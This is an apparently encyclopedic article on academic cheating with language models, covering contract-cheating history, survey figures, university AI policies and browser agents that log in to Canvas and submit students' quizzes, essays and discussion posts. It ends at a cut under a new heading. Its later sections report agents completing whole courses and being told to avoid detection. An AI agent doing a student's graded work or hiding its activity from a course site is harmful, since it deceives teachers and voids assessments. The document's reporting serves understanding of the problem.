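# Academic Cheating with Large Language Models: Coursework, Exams, Paraphrasing and Research Papers

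## Cheating before language models: copying, collusion and bought essays

Academic misconduct means breaking the rules of a course, exam or publication so that a piece of work misrepresents who did it or how. Since late 2022, students and researchers have been able to do this with large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that write new text or code on request. An LLM can draft an essay, solve a problem set, answer an online exam, reword a copied passage or write most of a scientific paper, and it costs little or nothing to use. Many uses are allowed. Some courses let students check their grammar or even draft with an LLM, and some journals allow authors to do the same, so the number of people who use LLMs doesn't show how many cheat.

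Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own, whether a whole paper or two sentences without a footnote. Collusion is unauthorised collaboration on an assessment, and Monash University's *Glossary of academic integrity terms* lists sharing and copying notes as examples. The other person in collusion takes part willingly, while a plagiarised author usually does not. In exams, students smuggle in notes, read a neighbour's paper, get the questions from someone who sat the exam earlier, or send someone else to sit it.

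The term "contract cheating" is newer than the practice. Clarke and Lancaster (2006), in *Eliminating the successor to plagiarism?*, defined it as handing in, for academic credit, work that the student has paid a contractor to write. The two computer scientists manually monitored RentACoder, a site where customers put mostly legitimate programming jobs out to bid, and identified 12.3% of the bid requests as students' coursework. Regulators have since widened the term. *What is contract cheating?*, from Australia's higher-education regulator, TEQSA, counts any outsourcing of an assessment to a third party, so it covers a sister writing the essay for free, exam impersonation and the unauthorised use of file-sharing sites.

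LLM use fits awkwardly under contract cheating, because every version of contract cheating needs a second person and a student typing into a chatbot has none. The *Academic Integrity Principles and Lexicon* (2025) from QQI, Ireland's quality agency, lists unauthorised use of generative AI as a separate form of misconduct, which seems sensible.

### What the internet changed

Students were copying work and buying essays long before the web. In the mid-19th century, American fraternities kept old term papers for members to hand in again, and by the 1950s ghostwriters were advertising on campuses. The web made source material free, searchable and easy to paste. *A Campus Fad That's Being Copied* (Jerz, 2003) relays a New York Times report of a survey in which 38% of undergraduates said they had taken anything from a few sentences to a full paragraph from the web in the past year without citing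 it. Almost half the students thought such copying was trivial or not cheating at all. In a much smaller survey three years earlier, 10% had said they copied this way.

Essay mills moved online as well. Customers gave a topic, a length and a deadline and paid by the page, while essay banks sold existing essays for less. Freelancing sites let students hire a writer directly. On homework-answer sites, of which Chegg became the best known, subscribers could look up solutions to textbook problems or post new questions for hired experts to answer. It was hard for universities to object to these sites outright because students could use the same page to study honestly or to copy answers to a graded problem set.

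Universities responded with similarity checkers, software that finds passages in a submission that match existing documents. The practice was still new when Christensen Hughes and McCabe surveyed 11 Canadian institutions in 2002 and 2003. *Academic Misconduct within Higher Education in Canada* (2006) reports that 22% of teaching staff had used the internet and software such as Turnitin to confirm plagiarism. Turnitin use was 39% among arts faculty and 2% among agriculture faculty.

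However, a plagiarism checker can only flag text that matches a source. It easily finds text pasted from the web, and it finds an essay-bank paper if an earlier buyer has already handed it in. An essay written to order has no source to match unless the hired writer copied, so the marker has to rely on indirect signs, such as a student being unable to discuss the argument. Essay sellers understood this and advertised their work as "plagiarism-free".

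*Contracting to Cheat in Higher Education* (2022), the UK Quality Assurance Agency's guidance for universities, explains that a new English law makes it a crime to provide essay-writing services to students for money or to advertise them. The law does not apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

### How many students cheated

Most evidence of how common this cheating was comes from surveys of students. In 1963 William Bowers surveyed students on 99 American campuses and received 5,422 responses. Donald McCabe of Rutgers University added to twelve of Bowers's questions to make a list of 28 behaviours, and surveyed students with versions of it for more than twenty years. His *Cheating among college and university students* (2005) drew on responses from over 80,000 students in the United States and Canada. According to Plagiarism.org's *Plagiarism*, 36% of the 63,700 US undergraduates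 surveyed from 2002 to 2005 admitted to copying or paraphrasing a few sentences from the internet without a footnote, 7% to handing in work done by someone else, and 3% to getting a paper from a term-paper mill.

The Canadian survey is similar and gives more detail. Christensen Hughes and McCabe emailed everyone at the 11 institutions a link to an anonymous online questionnaire. Between 5% and 25% replied, including 13,644 undergraduates who reported on the past year. The survey also asked students and faculty how serious they considered each behaviour.

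| Behaviour | Undergraduates who did it at least once | Undergraduates who call it trivial or not cheating | Faculty who call it trivial or not cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with others on an individual assignment | 45% | 79% | 27% |
| Copying a few sentences from the internet without a footnote | 35% | 48% | 28% |
| Fabricating or falsifying a bibliography | 17% | 44% | 12% |
| Turning in work done by someone else | 9% | 18% | 3% |
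| Using forbidden notes in a test | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Turning in a paper mostly from a mill that charged | 1% | 9% | 1% |

Headline rates don't show this spread. By McCabe's usual definition, 53% of these undergraduates had committed "serious cheating on written work". That definition includes both copying a few sentences without a footnote, which a third of them had done, and buying a paper, which 1% had done. The same caution applies to the International Center for Academic Integrity's totals, as relayed by the University of British Columbia. Of more than 71,000 undergraduates, 39% admitted cheating on tests and 62% on written assignments, 68% in all.

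The broadest baseline for bought work alone is a 2018 systematic review that pooled 71 survey samples, covering 54,514 students between 1978 and 2016. Overall, 3.52% admitted to paying someone else to do their work. In the samples from 2014 onwards the figure was 15.7%, which the review scaled up to some 31 million students worldwide. The surveys are weak evidence for such an estimate. Seven in ten samples consisted of whoever volunteered, the overall response rate was under 6% in the 39 samples that allowed an estimate, and more than half had no clear promise of anonymity. People who have bought essays probably avoid such questionnaires, so the true share could well be higher. It is less clear whether the share rose as steeply as the figures suggest. The most common form of cheating in each sample also rose over the years, and its trend did not differ significantly from that of bought work,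 so some of the increase may reflect more cheating in general, or more willingness to admit it.

To address the under-reporting, Guy Curtis, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and colleagues surveyed 4,098 students at 12 Australian institutions, using a method that gives respondents an incentive to tell the truth. *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating* (2021) reports that 2.46 times as many students admitted to submitting ghostwritten work with the incentive as without it. In *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating* (2021), Curtis estimated that 8 to 11% of students submit assignments done by someone else, compared with earlier estimates of 2 to 4%, and that universities fail to catch over 95% of these students. The team also found that swapping assignments was more common than buying or selling them,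 according to Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* (2021).

### Comparing the decades

The closest thing to a continuous record of cheating from the 1960s to 2022 is a repeat survey. In 1993, McCabe returned to nine of the campuses that Bowers had surveyed thirty years before. *Factors Influencing Engineering Students' Decisions to Cheat by Type of Assessment*, by Passow, Mayhew and colleagues, gives the results. The share of students admitting to any cheating barely changed, from 82% to 84%, but copying from another student in an exam doubled from 26% to 52% and unpermitted collaboration rose from 11% to 49%, while plagiarism fell slightly from 30% to 26%. McCabe and Bowers also compared male students over those thirty years. According to Bertram Gallant's (2022) summary in *The ICAI Reader*, they found a dramatic rise in collaboration but little support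 for the popular belief in a general surge in cheating.

After 2002 the trend seems to reverse. *Cheating and Honor* (McCabe, 2024) reported falling rates for most behaviours through 2013, including internet plagiarism. This surprised McCabe, because newspapers were describing an epidemic. McCabe gave reasons to doubt the decline. The earlier surveys were on paper and the later ones were online, where students may admit less for fear of being traced. The campuses surveyed also changed from year to year, because each school decided whether to take part. Some behaviours also have no early baseline, such as internet plagiarism, which did not exist in 1963.

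The share of McCabe's respondents who considered small-scale internet copying trivial or not cheating also fell, from 43% in 2002–03 to 33% ten years later. Students who take an offence more seriously may commit it less, but they may also be less willing to admit it, and a questionnaire cannot separate the two effects.

The problem is worse across research teams, because they count different things. Passow and colleagues describe a 2001 review by Brown and Emmett of 22 studies, each of which combined between 2 and 36 separate behaviours into an "overall level of cheating". In the study with 36, only 7% of students thought one of the behaviours was misconduct, while 96% thought another was. Brown and Emmett suspected that studies with high rates had defined cheating too broadly, a point that Yu and colleagues (2019) take up in *What Contributes to College Students Cheating*. Some questionnaires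 ask about the past year and others about a whole degree, which alone would change the totals considerably.

The usable baseline for the years before LLMs is therefore a set of figures for single behaviours, each from a single survey. Roughly a third of students copied a few sentences from the web in a given year. Rates for bought work ranged from 1% in Canada to Curtis's 11% in Australia, and differences in how the surveys asked about it probably account for much of that gap.

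### One essay by three routes

An LLM is trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which fragment of text comes next. It answers a request by picking a likely next fragment, adding it to the text so far and repeating, a couple of thousand times for a short essay. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same request made twice produces two different essays. Neither is a copy of a stored document, though models do sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in their training text. Researchers had worked with such models for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat page that let any student with a browser use one, in November 2022.

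Suppose a second-year history student has until Monday to write a 1,500-word essay on how far the Reform Act of 1832 changed who held power in one English town. The student could paste the essay together from web pages, pay someone to write it, or ask an LLM to.

| | Copied | Bought | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Nothing | About US$48 from a cheap writer, more from a traditional essay mill | Nothing, or part of a monthly subscription |
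| Time | An evening of searching and stitching | Hours or days of waiting | Minutes |
| Who else knows | Nobody | The writer, and often a firm with a payment record | No person, though the chatbot company may keep a log |
| Fit to the question | Whatever the web happens to hold | Written to the question by someone who never took the course | Written to the question, with as many revisions as the student wants |
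| Source to match | Yes | None, unless the writer copied or resold the essay | Usually none |

The US$48 comes from a study of 96 low-cost providers, who charged about US$32 per 1,000 words. That is a lot for a student on a tight budget, and the essay comes from a stranger who might miss the deadline, write badly or later threaten to tell the university. The web has many pages on the Reform Act but may have very little on the town, so a copied essay drifts off the question, and a similarity checker can also flag it. The student can paste the assignment sheet and reading list into an LLM, then change the town and have a new draft a minute later. The draft may contain errors about the town or cite a book that does not exist, and a student who knows little about 1832 will not notice.

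Similarity checkers were already no use against essays written to order. Cost and the need to trust someone presumably discouraged students from buying them, and an LLM removes most of both obstacles. But students also judged buying a paper more harshly than copying. In the Canadian survey, 1% of undergraduates had bought a paper and 35% had copied from the web. Nearly half thought copying a few sentences was trivial or no offence, while 9% thought so of buying a paper. How common generated essays become will depend much on whether handing one in feels to students more like copying or more like buying.

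A student also has to decide to pay a ghostwriter, but can come to rely on an LLM without ever making such a decision. Our history student might first ask what the Reform Act was, which hardly any teacher would mind, then ask for an outline and for help with a clumsy paragraph, and by Sunday night have an essay that the model mostly wrote.

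## When using AI counts as misconduct

Whether the history student has cheated depends on the definition, and researchers use several. In *It's OK Because*, Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) note that some studies define cheating with AI as handing in generated work as one's own, others as using AI without permission or acknowledgement, and others according to the rules of the particular task.

Each of these definitions catches part of the problem. Using an LLM is clearly misconduct when all of the following are true:

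- a rule, or an expectation that any reasonable student would share, forbids the help;
- the student presents the result as unaided work;
- the help replaces the skill that the assignment tests.

An essay pasted from a chatbot in a course that bans AI meets all three conditions. Many other cases meet only one or two.

A course may have no rule on AI, or students may read the rule differently from the teacher who wrote it. One of the 20 US undergraduates whom Kim and colleagues interviewed thought that pasting AI text was fine because the syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas. Others mixed up the policies of different courses. If a syllabus has no rule on AI, that doesn't settle whether using it is misconduct, since students are expected to know that nobody else may write their essays, even if no teacher tells them so. But they learned that expectation over many years of schooling, and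 they have had much less time to form one about LLMs. Rules also change. In April 2025 the University of Sydney still told students that any unapproved use of AI in assessed work was a breach of academic integrity. Since the second semester of that year, according to its *Academic integrity* (2026), students may use AI for a take-home essay without committing a breach if they acknowledge it.

A student who uses a chatbot against the rules but says so on the cover sheet deceives nobody. They have broken a rule and may well lose marks, but this is closer to ignoring the word limit than to fraud. Conversely, students at Sydney who use AI with permission can still be guilty of a breach if they don't acknowledge it. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of misconduct procedures at all 140 UK universities, reports that universities rely more and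 more on such declarations. Yet a missing declaration is weak evidence of an intention to deceive. Ansari's *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a UK business school where 74% of students did not complete the compulsory declaration.

Whether AI help replaces a skill being tested depends on the purpose of the assignment, which teachers don't always spell out. An essay on 1832 might test knowledge of the period, judgement about evidence, the ability to build an argument or clear English, and probably tests a mixture. AI can also replace a skill without the student doing anything wrong. If a teacher allows any use of AI and then treats the grade as proof that the student can write, the grade is misleading and the fault lies with the assignment. Ansari, following the Australian assessment researcher Phillip Dawson, considers misleading grades a bigger problem than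 cheating.

### Hard cases

Using AI to correct grammar is rarely misconduct. A history student who runs a finished draft through a grammar checker has still done the historical work, and the University of Sydney's *Using artificial intelligence tools responsibly* does not require students to acknowledge basic spelling and grammar tools. In a writing course, though, the same corrections replace work the student is graded on. *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (Perkins, Roe and Furze, 2024) describes a course in which students write by hand under supervision, because grammar software or a chatbot would hide whether they can write correct sentences themselves.

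Suppose instead that the student drafts the essay in Vietnamese and has an LLM translate it. The argument, evidence and paragraph order are still the student's, but all the English wording comes from the model. Sydney requires students to declare translation tools, and previously advised against them because they can reduce learning. Translating the essay this way seems acceptable in a history course if the student declares it, unless the university also intends the degree to certify a graduate's written English.

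A generated outline leaves little trace in the wording, which may be why people mind it less than generated prose. Kim and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which students and instructors largely agreed about using AI for ideas and revision but disagreed about generated prose. Accepting generated outlines seems too lenient for a history essay, where much of the work is deciding what to argue and in what order. A student who fills in a generated outline with their own sentences may have skipped more of the assignment than one who wrote a rough essay and had a model polish it.

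Code completion suggests the next lines as a student types. Professional programmers use it, and Perkins and colleagues give the example of a third-year computer science course where students may use any AI coding tool and the teacher grades how well they design a solution and direct the tools. In a first-year course, the point may be to learn to write a loop, which the tool can do for the student. Because suggestions can appear without the student asking, it is hard to call accepting one dishonest unless the teacher has told the class to switch the feature off.

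The hardest case to judge is a clumsy paragraph by the student that the model rewrites fluently while keeping the same point. Some of the students whom Kim and colleagues interviewed regarded any AI text that reflected their own beliefs or style as their own writing. That view is partly reasonable for a single paragraph, since a friend could have made much the same edits, although Sydney would still require a declaration. It is no longer reasonable when the model has rewritten every paragraph and the teacher is giving marks for clarity that came from the model.

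A student might generate a full answer and study it until they understand it. If they then hand in the generated text, they are still falsely claiming to have written it. If they write their own version without looking at it, the words are theirs, though the model did the hard part of working out an answer. Students have long used worked solutions like this, so it is probably not misconduct unless the teacher has forbidden it. It may be a poor way to study, though. Ansari describes a randomised trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, against 68.5% for those who had studied in traditional ways. Only 85 of the 120 enrolled students took that test.

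### Is generated text plagiarism?

A university also has to decide which offence clear cases of misconduct fall under. A generated essay is awkward to call plagiarism, because the student usually has not copied another author.

People who call it plagiarism anyway can reply that the reader is the one deceived. A student who copies an anonymous leaflet commits plagiarism even though no author will ever complain. The University of Sydney already expects students to cite the work of "other people or technologies", and some researchers speak of "AI-giarism". Students know the word plagiarism, and universities have procedures for it. Calling it plagiarism also answers the common excuse that copying AI text harms no other human being, which a few students gave Kim and colleagues. One student argued that an AI has no soul and is owed no credit. That may be a good reason to think the student hasn't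 wronged the chatbot, but it doesn't justify deceiving the teacher who graded the essay or being unfair to classmates who wrote their own.

Citing the source is enough to avoid plagiarism, but a student who credits a chatbot for all 1,500 words of an essay has still not written it.

Generated work can be treated as contract cheating, where the offence is outsourcing the work. In both cases the text is new and the student may not even have read it. The two practices also overlap. The University of Sydney reports that some contract-cheating providers already use AI to improve their services, and it doesn't expect AI to make contract cheating less common. But the category is a poor fit for small amounts of help. Students usually hire a ghostwriter for a whole assignment, while LLM help ranges from correcting a comma to writing a thesis, and it would be harsh to put a student with one rewritten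 paragraph in the same class as someone who bought an essay. English law on contract cheating also relies on prosecuting essay sellers, and generated work has no such seller.

A separate offence of unauthorised AI use, as in the Irish lexicon, makes permission the central question. This suits AI because a teacher may require it in one assignment and forbid it in the next, whereas no sensible teacher permits plagiarism or ghostwriting. However, the offence depends on a clear rule for every task. It also covers both a generated outline and a generated thesis, so universities have to distinguish between them through the penalty. On balance, a separate offence seems the best fit, as long as universities treat passing off a wholly generated essay as seriously as passing off a bought one.

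### How universities draw the line

Outright bans now seem to be rare. Ansari collected 55 policy documents, about two-thirds of them from universities. Four prohibit AI by default, 24 permit it within limits and 14 leave the decision to teachers or departments. Those four are from Oxford, Stanford, one faculty of Imperial College London and the University of Toronto's Mississauga campus. Ansari chose the documents for variety, nearly half are British, and about ten are publisher or editorial policies that govern authors, so the counts are better evidence of which approaches exist than of how common each is.

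Of the 55 documents, 31 define categories of permitted use. University College London has three, and ZHAW, a Swiss university, has nine. The best-known scheme is the AI Assessment Scale, which Perkins and colleagues revised in late 2024. One level of the original scale allowed students to use AI only for editing and required them to attach their unedited work as an appendix. The revision dropped the appendix because nobody can reliably check that it is the student's original work.

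| Level | What students may use AI for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Nothing, under supervision and without devices | A handwritten exercise in a writing course |
| 2. AI-assisted planning | Ideas and research, where the plan is the graded work | The storyboard for a student documentary |
| 3. AI-assisted task completion | Drafting, editing and analysing data | The write-up of an experiment the students ran themselves |
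| 4. Full AI | Any part of the task | A third-year programming assignment |
| 5. AI exploration | New uses that students and teachers devise together | A system that gives dancers feedback on their movement |

The University of Stirling in Scotland has included the scale in all its online course pages since autumn 2025. Ontario Tech University in Canada uses a six-level adaptation, and instructors choose a level for each assignment, so two assignments in one course can have different rules. Other universities, including Harvard and Carnegie Mellon, also leave the wording to instructors and offer them sample policies to paste into a syllabus.

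Perkins and colleagues concede that nothing stops a student at home from treating a level 2 task as level 4. They want level 1 used only under supervision, and they see the other levels as a way for teachers and students to talk about which help is useful. Furze (2025) states in *How I use the AI Assessment Scale* that the scale is not a tool for assessment security.

The University of Sydney dropped limits on AI that it could not enforce. In November 2024 it announced that from the following semester it would allow AI by default outside exams and tests, although teachers could still opt out (University of Sydney, 2024). From the second semester of 2025 it divided all assessment into two "lanes", secure and open. Students do secure assessments in person under supervision, and examiners decide whether to allow AI. In open assessments, teachers cannot ban or restrict AI, according to *The Sydney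 Assessment Framework*. Supervision of secure assessments extends to smart glasses, rings and earpieces. Because this supervision is expensive and intrusive, Sydney wants secure assessments at a few points across a degree instead of in every course.

The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* rules out scales and traffic lights for open work, on the grounds that an unenforceable restriction damages the validity of the assessment. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives similar reasoning. The regulator considers detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible" and warns that, in most tasks, allowing some AI effectively allows it for the whole task. UNE's *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA* describes a similar two-lane split, due to start in 2026 at Australia's University of New England.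 The University of Auckland has also drawn on Sydney's model.

Under the two-lane model, the history student could generate the entire Reform Act essay and acknowledge it without committing misconduct. Sydney responds that a student who skips the learning will fail the secure assessments later. That is true only if those assessments test the same skills, and a two-hour exam is a poor test of whether someone can spend a week researching a town.

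In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue generally against rules like the scale's. They distinguish discursive changes, which are instructions that students can ignore, from structural changes, which alter the task itself. In an example from their article for the news site Stuff, telling students that they may use AI only to edit a take-home essay is discursive, while replacing the essay with a series of in-class writing tasks is structural. They argue that traffic-light schemes create an "enforcement illusion", because the schemes lack the police and cameras that enforce real traffic lights. Liu helped devise Sydney's model, so he has a stake in this argument.

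Carrigan (2026) replies that clear expectations let norms form and let universities run more targeted malpractice processes. Guy Curtis, the psychologist behind the Australian estimates of bought work, objects to the two-lane model itself. According to Ansari, Curtis wants a third lane for limited AI use, which universities would police with several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors.

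Both sides have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. If nobody can enforce a rule, an employer can learn very little from it about what a grade means. But breaking the rule can still be dishonest, just as a student whose sister wrote the essay was cheating even if nobody could ever have found out.

### Judging the same case differently

Students often disagree about a case even when the rules are the same. Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Did Alice Do Wrong?*, surveyed 262 students at the University of Toronto Scarborough and 48 at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea in autumn 2024. Both universities left AI rules to individual instructors. The students read eight short stories about Alice, a beginner who uses AI for a programming assignment. In one story she reads the generated code, closes the window and writes her own. In another she pastes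 the code in, then deletes and rewrites it one function at a time. In a third she has the tool fix a bug and copies the result into her work. For each story, students rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether Alice had acted unethically and whether she had broken their institution's rules.

The Canadian students averaged 2.6 on ethics and 2.81 on rules, and the Korean students averaged 1.78 and 1.80. Both groups were below the neutral point of 3, so on average neither thought Alice had done wrong. The gap was widest in the stories where she kept copied code in her final program. The researchers attribute the gap to culture, such as a stronger emphasis on individual originality in Canada. That may be right, but the samples also differed in other ways. The Canadians were taking introductory programming, while the Koreans were taking data science courses, one of them about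 the ethics of data. The study also covered only one university in each country.

The amount of generated code in the final program affected the ratings far more than how much Alice understood. If that result holds up, students care more about whose code Alice submitted than about whether she learned the skill the assignment tests. The evidence is weak, though. In two of the stories Alice reads the generated code, closes the window and writes her own, yet Harrington and colleagues classed her understanding as low in one and high in the other.

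In *Same Rules, Mixed Messages*, Payne, Hackney and colleagues (2026) asked 538 students, 22 teaching assistants and 6 instructors at Georgia Tech to class 13 scenarios as serious cheating, trivial cheating or no cheating. In one, a student writes their own program and asks ChatGPT to help find an error. In another, a student asks ChatGPT to explain a concept and reuses a little of the code from the explanation. The three groups judged the scenarios differently, although six instructors are too few to represent teachers in general. Instructors mostly attributed cheating to grade pressure and laziness, while students and teaching assistants more often cited gaps in prior knowledge and trouble managing time.

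Age or type of school also seems to matter. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of computing students, 65.1% of high school students thought it ethical to generate small parts of an assignment automatically, compared with 58.6% of college students and 43% of university students.

Interviews suggest that individual students and teachers are confused, as well as institutions. For *Where's the line?*, Corbin, Dawson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 students and 12 staff at a large Australian university. Many of the students had worked out their own complicated ethical systems, each different, and teachers described the emotional strain of explaining a boundary they were unsure of themselves.

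Clearer rules would help students like the one who took "idea generation" as permission to paste. But many of the students Kim and colleagues interviewed said they knew the course policy but followed rules that made more sense to them, and several broke even those. The researchers counted 23 different justifications. A better syllabus is unlikely to change this attitude much, though the interviews can't show how common it is, because the researchers recruited only students who used AI for writing at least sometimes.

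## Coursework: what language models can complete for a student

LLMs can now do most coursework well. A committee that MIT (2026) appointed to study AI in its teaching concluded, after five months of meetings, that the tools can give credible answers to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs, science problems and code. This is a judgement and not a test result, but it comes from people who set such assignments at a university known for difficult ones.

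Older test scores were lower. In a study published in 2024, Borges and colleagues at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions from 50 of its courses. GPT-4 answered 65.8% correctly on average. For 85.1% of the questions, at least one of several ways of phrasing the request produced a correct answer, though that is little help to a student who can't tell which answer is correct. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the study is now mostly useful as a record of how earlier models performed.

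### Assignment by assignment

Language models have become better at solving problem sets. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested a range of models on assignment questions from a Python course and a game theory course, collecting ten answers to each question from each model. The models could generally solve the Python questions and came close to full marks on the easy game theory questions. Older models did worse on the medium and hard game theory questions. Accuracy on these rose steadily with newer models, but some errors remained.

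Programming assignments are especially suited to LLMs because they usually come with a precise description of the program, and often with tests. The student can run the generated code, paste any error message back and repeat until the tests pass. Introductory courses are the most exposed. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) reports that LLMs can complete most of the assignments in an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell. The course had no AI policy in 2023. In 2026 it required students to use AI, and they also built a language model to understand how it works. Larger projects are less safe than they used to be. The MIT committee notes that teachers of MIT's advanced software engineering class once had to keep projects small and somewhat unrealistic, but can now expect students with AI coding tools to build nearly professional software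 in one term.

Essays are harder to score than code, and an essay can be credible without being good. A model writing the Reform Act essay is weaker on anything it has no access to, such as an unpublished parish record or what the seminar argued about in week four, unless the student supplies it. Teachers have tried to use this gap by asking for personal experience or a record of drafts, or by letting students choose the topic, but a model can invent a childhood memory or a plausible early draft as easily as it can write the essay. Anna Mills, an English professor at the College of Marin in California, uses all three methods in an online reading and writing course. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, she still expects that an AI system could complete much of that course.

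Discussion posts are even easier to complete with a language model. Online courses use them in place of classroom discussion, and a typical task is to write a paragraph about the week's reading and reply to two classmates. The posts are short and informal, and a student can paste in the reading and the classmates' posts. Quizzes on recorded lectures are also easy because they mostly test recall, and the model can answer from a transcript if there is one. Some courses check that the student has watched the video, but the course site can only record that it played.

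### What exposes generated work

The most dependable sign is that the student can't discuss the work. Durham University tells its students in *Agentic browsers and Companions* that a teacher who talks to them will notice that the submission doesn't match how they think and speak about the subject. Classmates notice too. In a 2026 survey of software engineering undergraduates, one student described peers who generated their assignments and then asked for help with the errors, plainly without understanding the code.

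This is the same clue that teachers had with bought essays, and it has the same drawback of taking time. Ten-minute conversations with 200 students would take more than 33 hours. The MIT committee recommends oral exams, portfolios and take-home work followed by a conversation in class, and accepts that these will need more teaching assistants and perhaps smaller classes.

Mistakes in coursework are becoming less useful as a clue that a student used a language model. Students make mistakes of their own, and the game theory results suggest that each new generation of models makes fewer errors. A reference to an invented book is still strong evidence of carelessness at the least.

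### From chatbot to browser agent

A student who cheats with a chatbot still has to open the course site, copy the question into the chat, copy the answer back and submit it. A browser agent, an AI system that operates websites, does these steps for the student. The agent's software sends an LLM the contents of a web page, sometimes as a screenshot. The LLM picks an action, such as clicking a button or typing in a box. The software performs the action and sends back the resulting page, and this repeats until the task is finished. With the student's login, an agent can open Canvas, a course site that many universities use, find what is due, write the answers and submit them.

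Our history student could type one sentence on Sunday night and find the next morning that an agent had submitted the essay, two discussion posts and a reading quiz. Mills points out that the student might never learn what the assignments were, so making them more interesting wouldn't help. With an agent, there is also no gradual slide from asking a question to handing in a generated essay. A student who gives an agent their password and tells it to do the coursework has made a decision, much like sending someone else to class under their name.

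Perplexity, an AI search company, made its Comet browser free for students in September 2025. Within weeks, a developer posted a 16-second clip of Comet completing what looked like a 45-minute web design assignment on Coursera, a site for online courses. The company's chief executive replied, "Absolutely don't do this", according to Roytburg (2025), in *Perplexity’s 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student using his free AI*. Marc Watkins, who writes about AI in higher education, objected that Perplexity was marketing Comet to students for the use its chief executive condemned. In *An Open Letter to Perplexity AI*, Watkins was unsure how well Comet did assignments but pointed to an impressive demonstration by another educator, Josh Brake, in his own Canvas course. Mills tried Comet on quizzes in a free Canvas account unconnected to her college, and it immediately began completing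 them. Some months earlier, Tim Mousel, another educator, had posted a video of an agent working through a Canvas course.

The people who ran these demonstrations chose the tasks, and nobody graded the results for credit. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three agents more systematically in February 2026, though on online surveys instead of coursework. With minimal instructions, Perplexity's agent completed ten out of ten surveys, Claude's five and Gemini's none. When the agents were told to avoid detection, Claude's completed only three and Perplexity's two, and some agents refused on ethical grounds. The agents also typed and clicked in distinctive patterns, which a course site could in principle look for.

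#### The warning from California

Community colleges have more at stake than MIT because they teach so many of their courses online. Mills cites a study in which 57% of the courses that California's community colleges offered in 2023 were fully online. In November 2025, California Virtual Campus, which supports this teaching, issued a warning titled *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI*. Faculty had reported that agents could log in to Canvas and complete quizzes, discussions and assignments, and that the activity looked mostly human. The warning is based on these reports and doesn't estimate how many students use agents.

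The colleges asked Instructure, the company that owns Canvas, to detect and block agents, and began piloting network restrictions, stricter logins and browsers that lock down a student's computer. Stricter logins seem the least promising, because they keep strangers out of an account, and here students give the agents access themselves. The colleges were reluctant to go back to supervised or handwritten exams, which would be hardest on working adults and students with disabilities.

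In December 2025, faculty committees at Foothill and De Anza Colleges (2025) repeated the request to Instructure and asked for tools that would show administrators patterns of automated activity. Instructure had earlier marked a similar request on its user forum "Will not consider", according to Mills. AI companies had not stopped their models from logging in to course sites and had ignored educators' requests that agents identify themselves there, according to *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of an August 2026 New York Times report. Perplexity argued that identification would put students' privacy and security at risk.

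AI agents are also technically difficult to detect. An agent working through the student's own browser and login sends the course site much the same clicks and keystrokes as the student would. Any label identifying the agent would have to come from the AI company, and a company that added one would risk losing customers to a company that didn't.

### The Einstein episode

In February 2026 Advait Paliwal, a 22-year-old who had left a master's programme at Brown University, launched Einstein, a service that offered to take over a student's Canvas account. Its website promised that Einstein would log in every day, watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework automatically, according to an Inside Higher Ed article reposted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Prices started at US$40 a month and rose to US$200, according to Durham University.

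A reporter tested the claims about the agent Einstein for The Atlantic's *Is Schoolwork Optional Now?* (2026) by enrolling in a free online statistics course. Einstein completed all eight modules and seven quizzes in under an hour with a perfect score, while the reporter barely looked at the course website. It took one quiz 15 times. A self-paced course that allows so many attempts is about the easiest case, and Einstein would have scored lower in a university course that allows one or two. The test does show that an agent can complete a whole course unattended, including the tedious work between quizzes.

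The service lasted only days. Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026) reports that, after a backlash, the company stopped promising to complete assignments, promoted flashcards and study plans instead, and took the site down on 26 February. Paliwal had received cease-and-desist letters from Instructure and the firm that licenses Albert Einstein's name.

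People disagreed about how much the episode mattered. Paliwal told The Atlantic that the aim was to alert educators to what AI could already do. Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, doubted this because someone trying to provoke educators would hardly rewrite the website to advertise a harmless tutor. Watkins thought Einstein was probably a thin layer over OpenClaw, a free agent program that people run on their own computers, and that such programs were too erratic and niche for most students. Watkins saw browsers like Comet as the more immediate threat because they are so easy to use. David Hitchcock, a historian at Canterbury Christ Church University, told Times Higher Education that Einstein merely distilled what general chatbots and agents already offered. Matthew Kirschenbaum, an English professor at the University of Virginia, called it "symptomatic" in 404 Media's *What’s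 the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* and doubted that anyone would be discussing Einstein in a year. These views are compatible, because the product was flimsy but depended on general tools that were already good enough to make it possible.

### Ability and use

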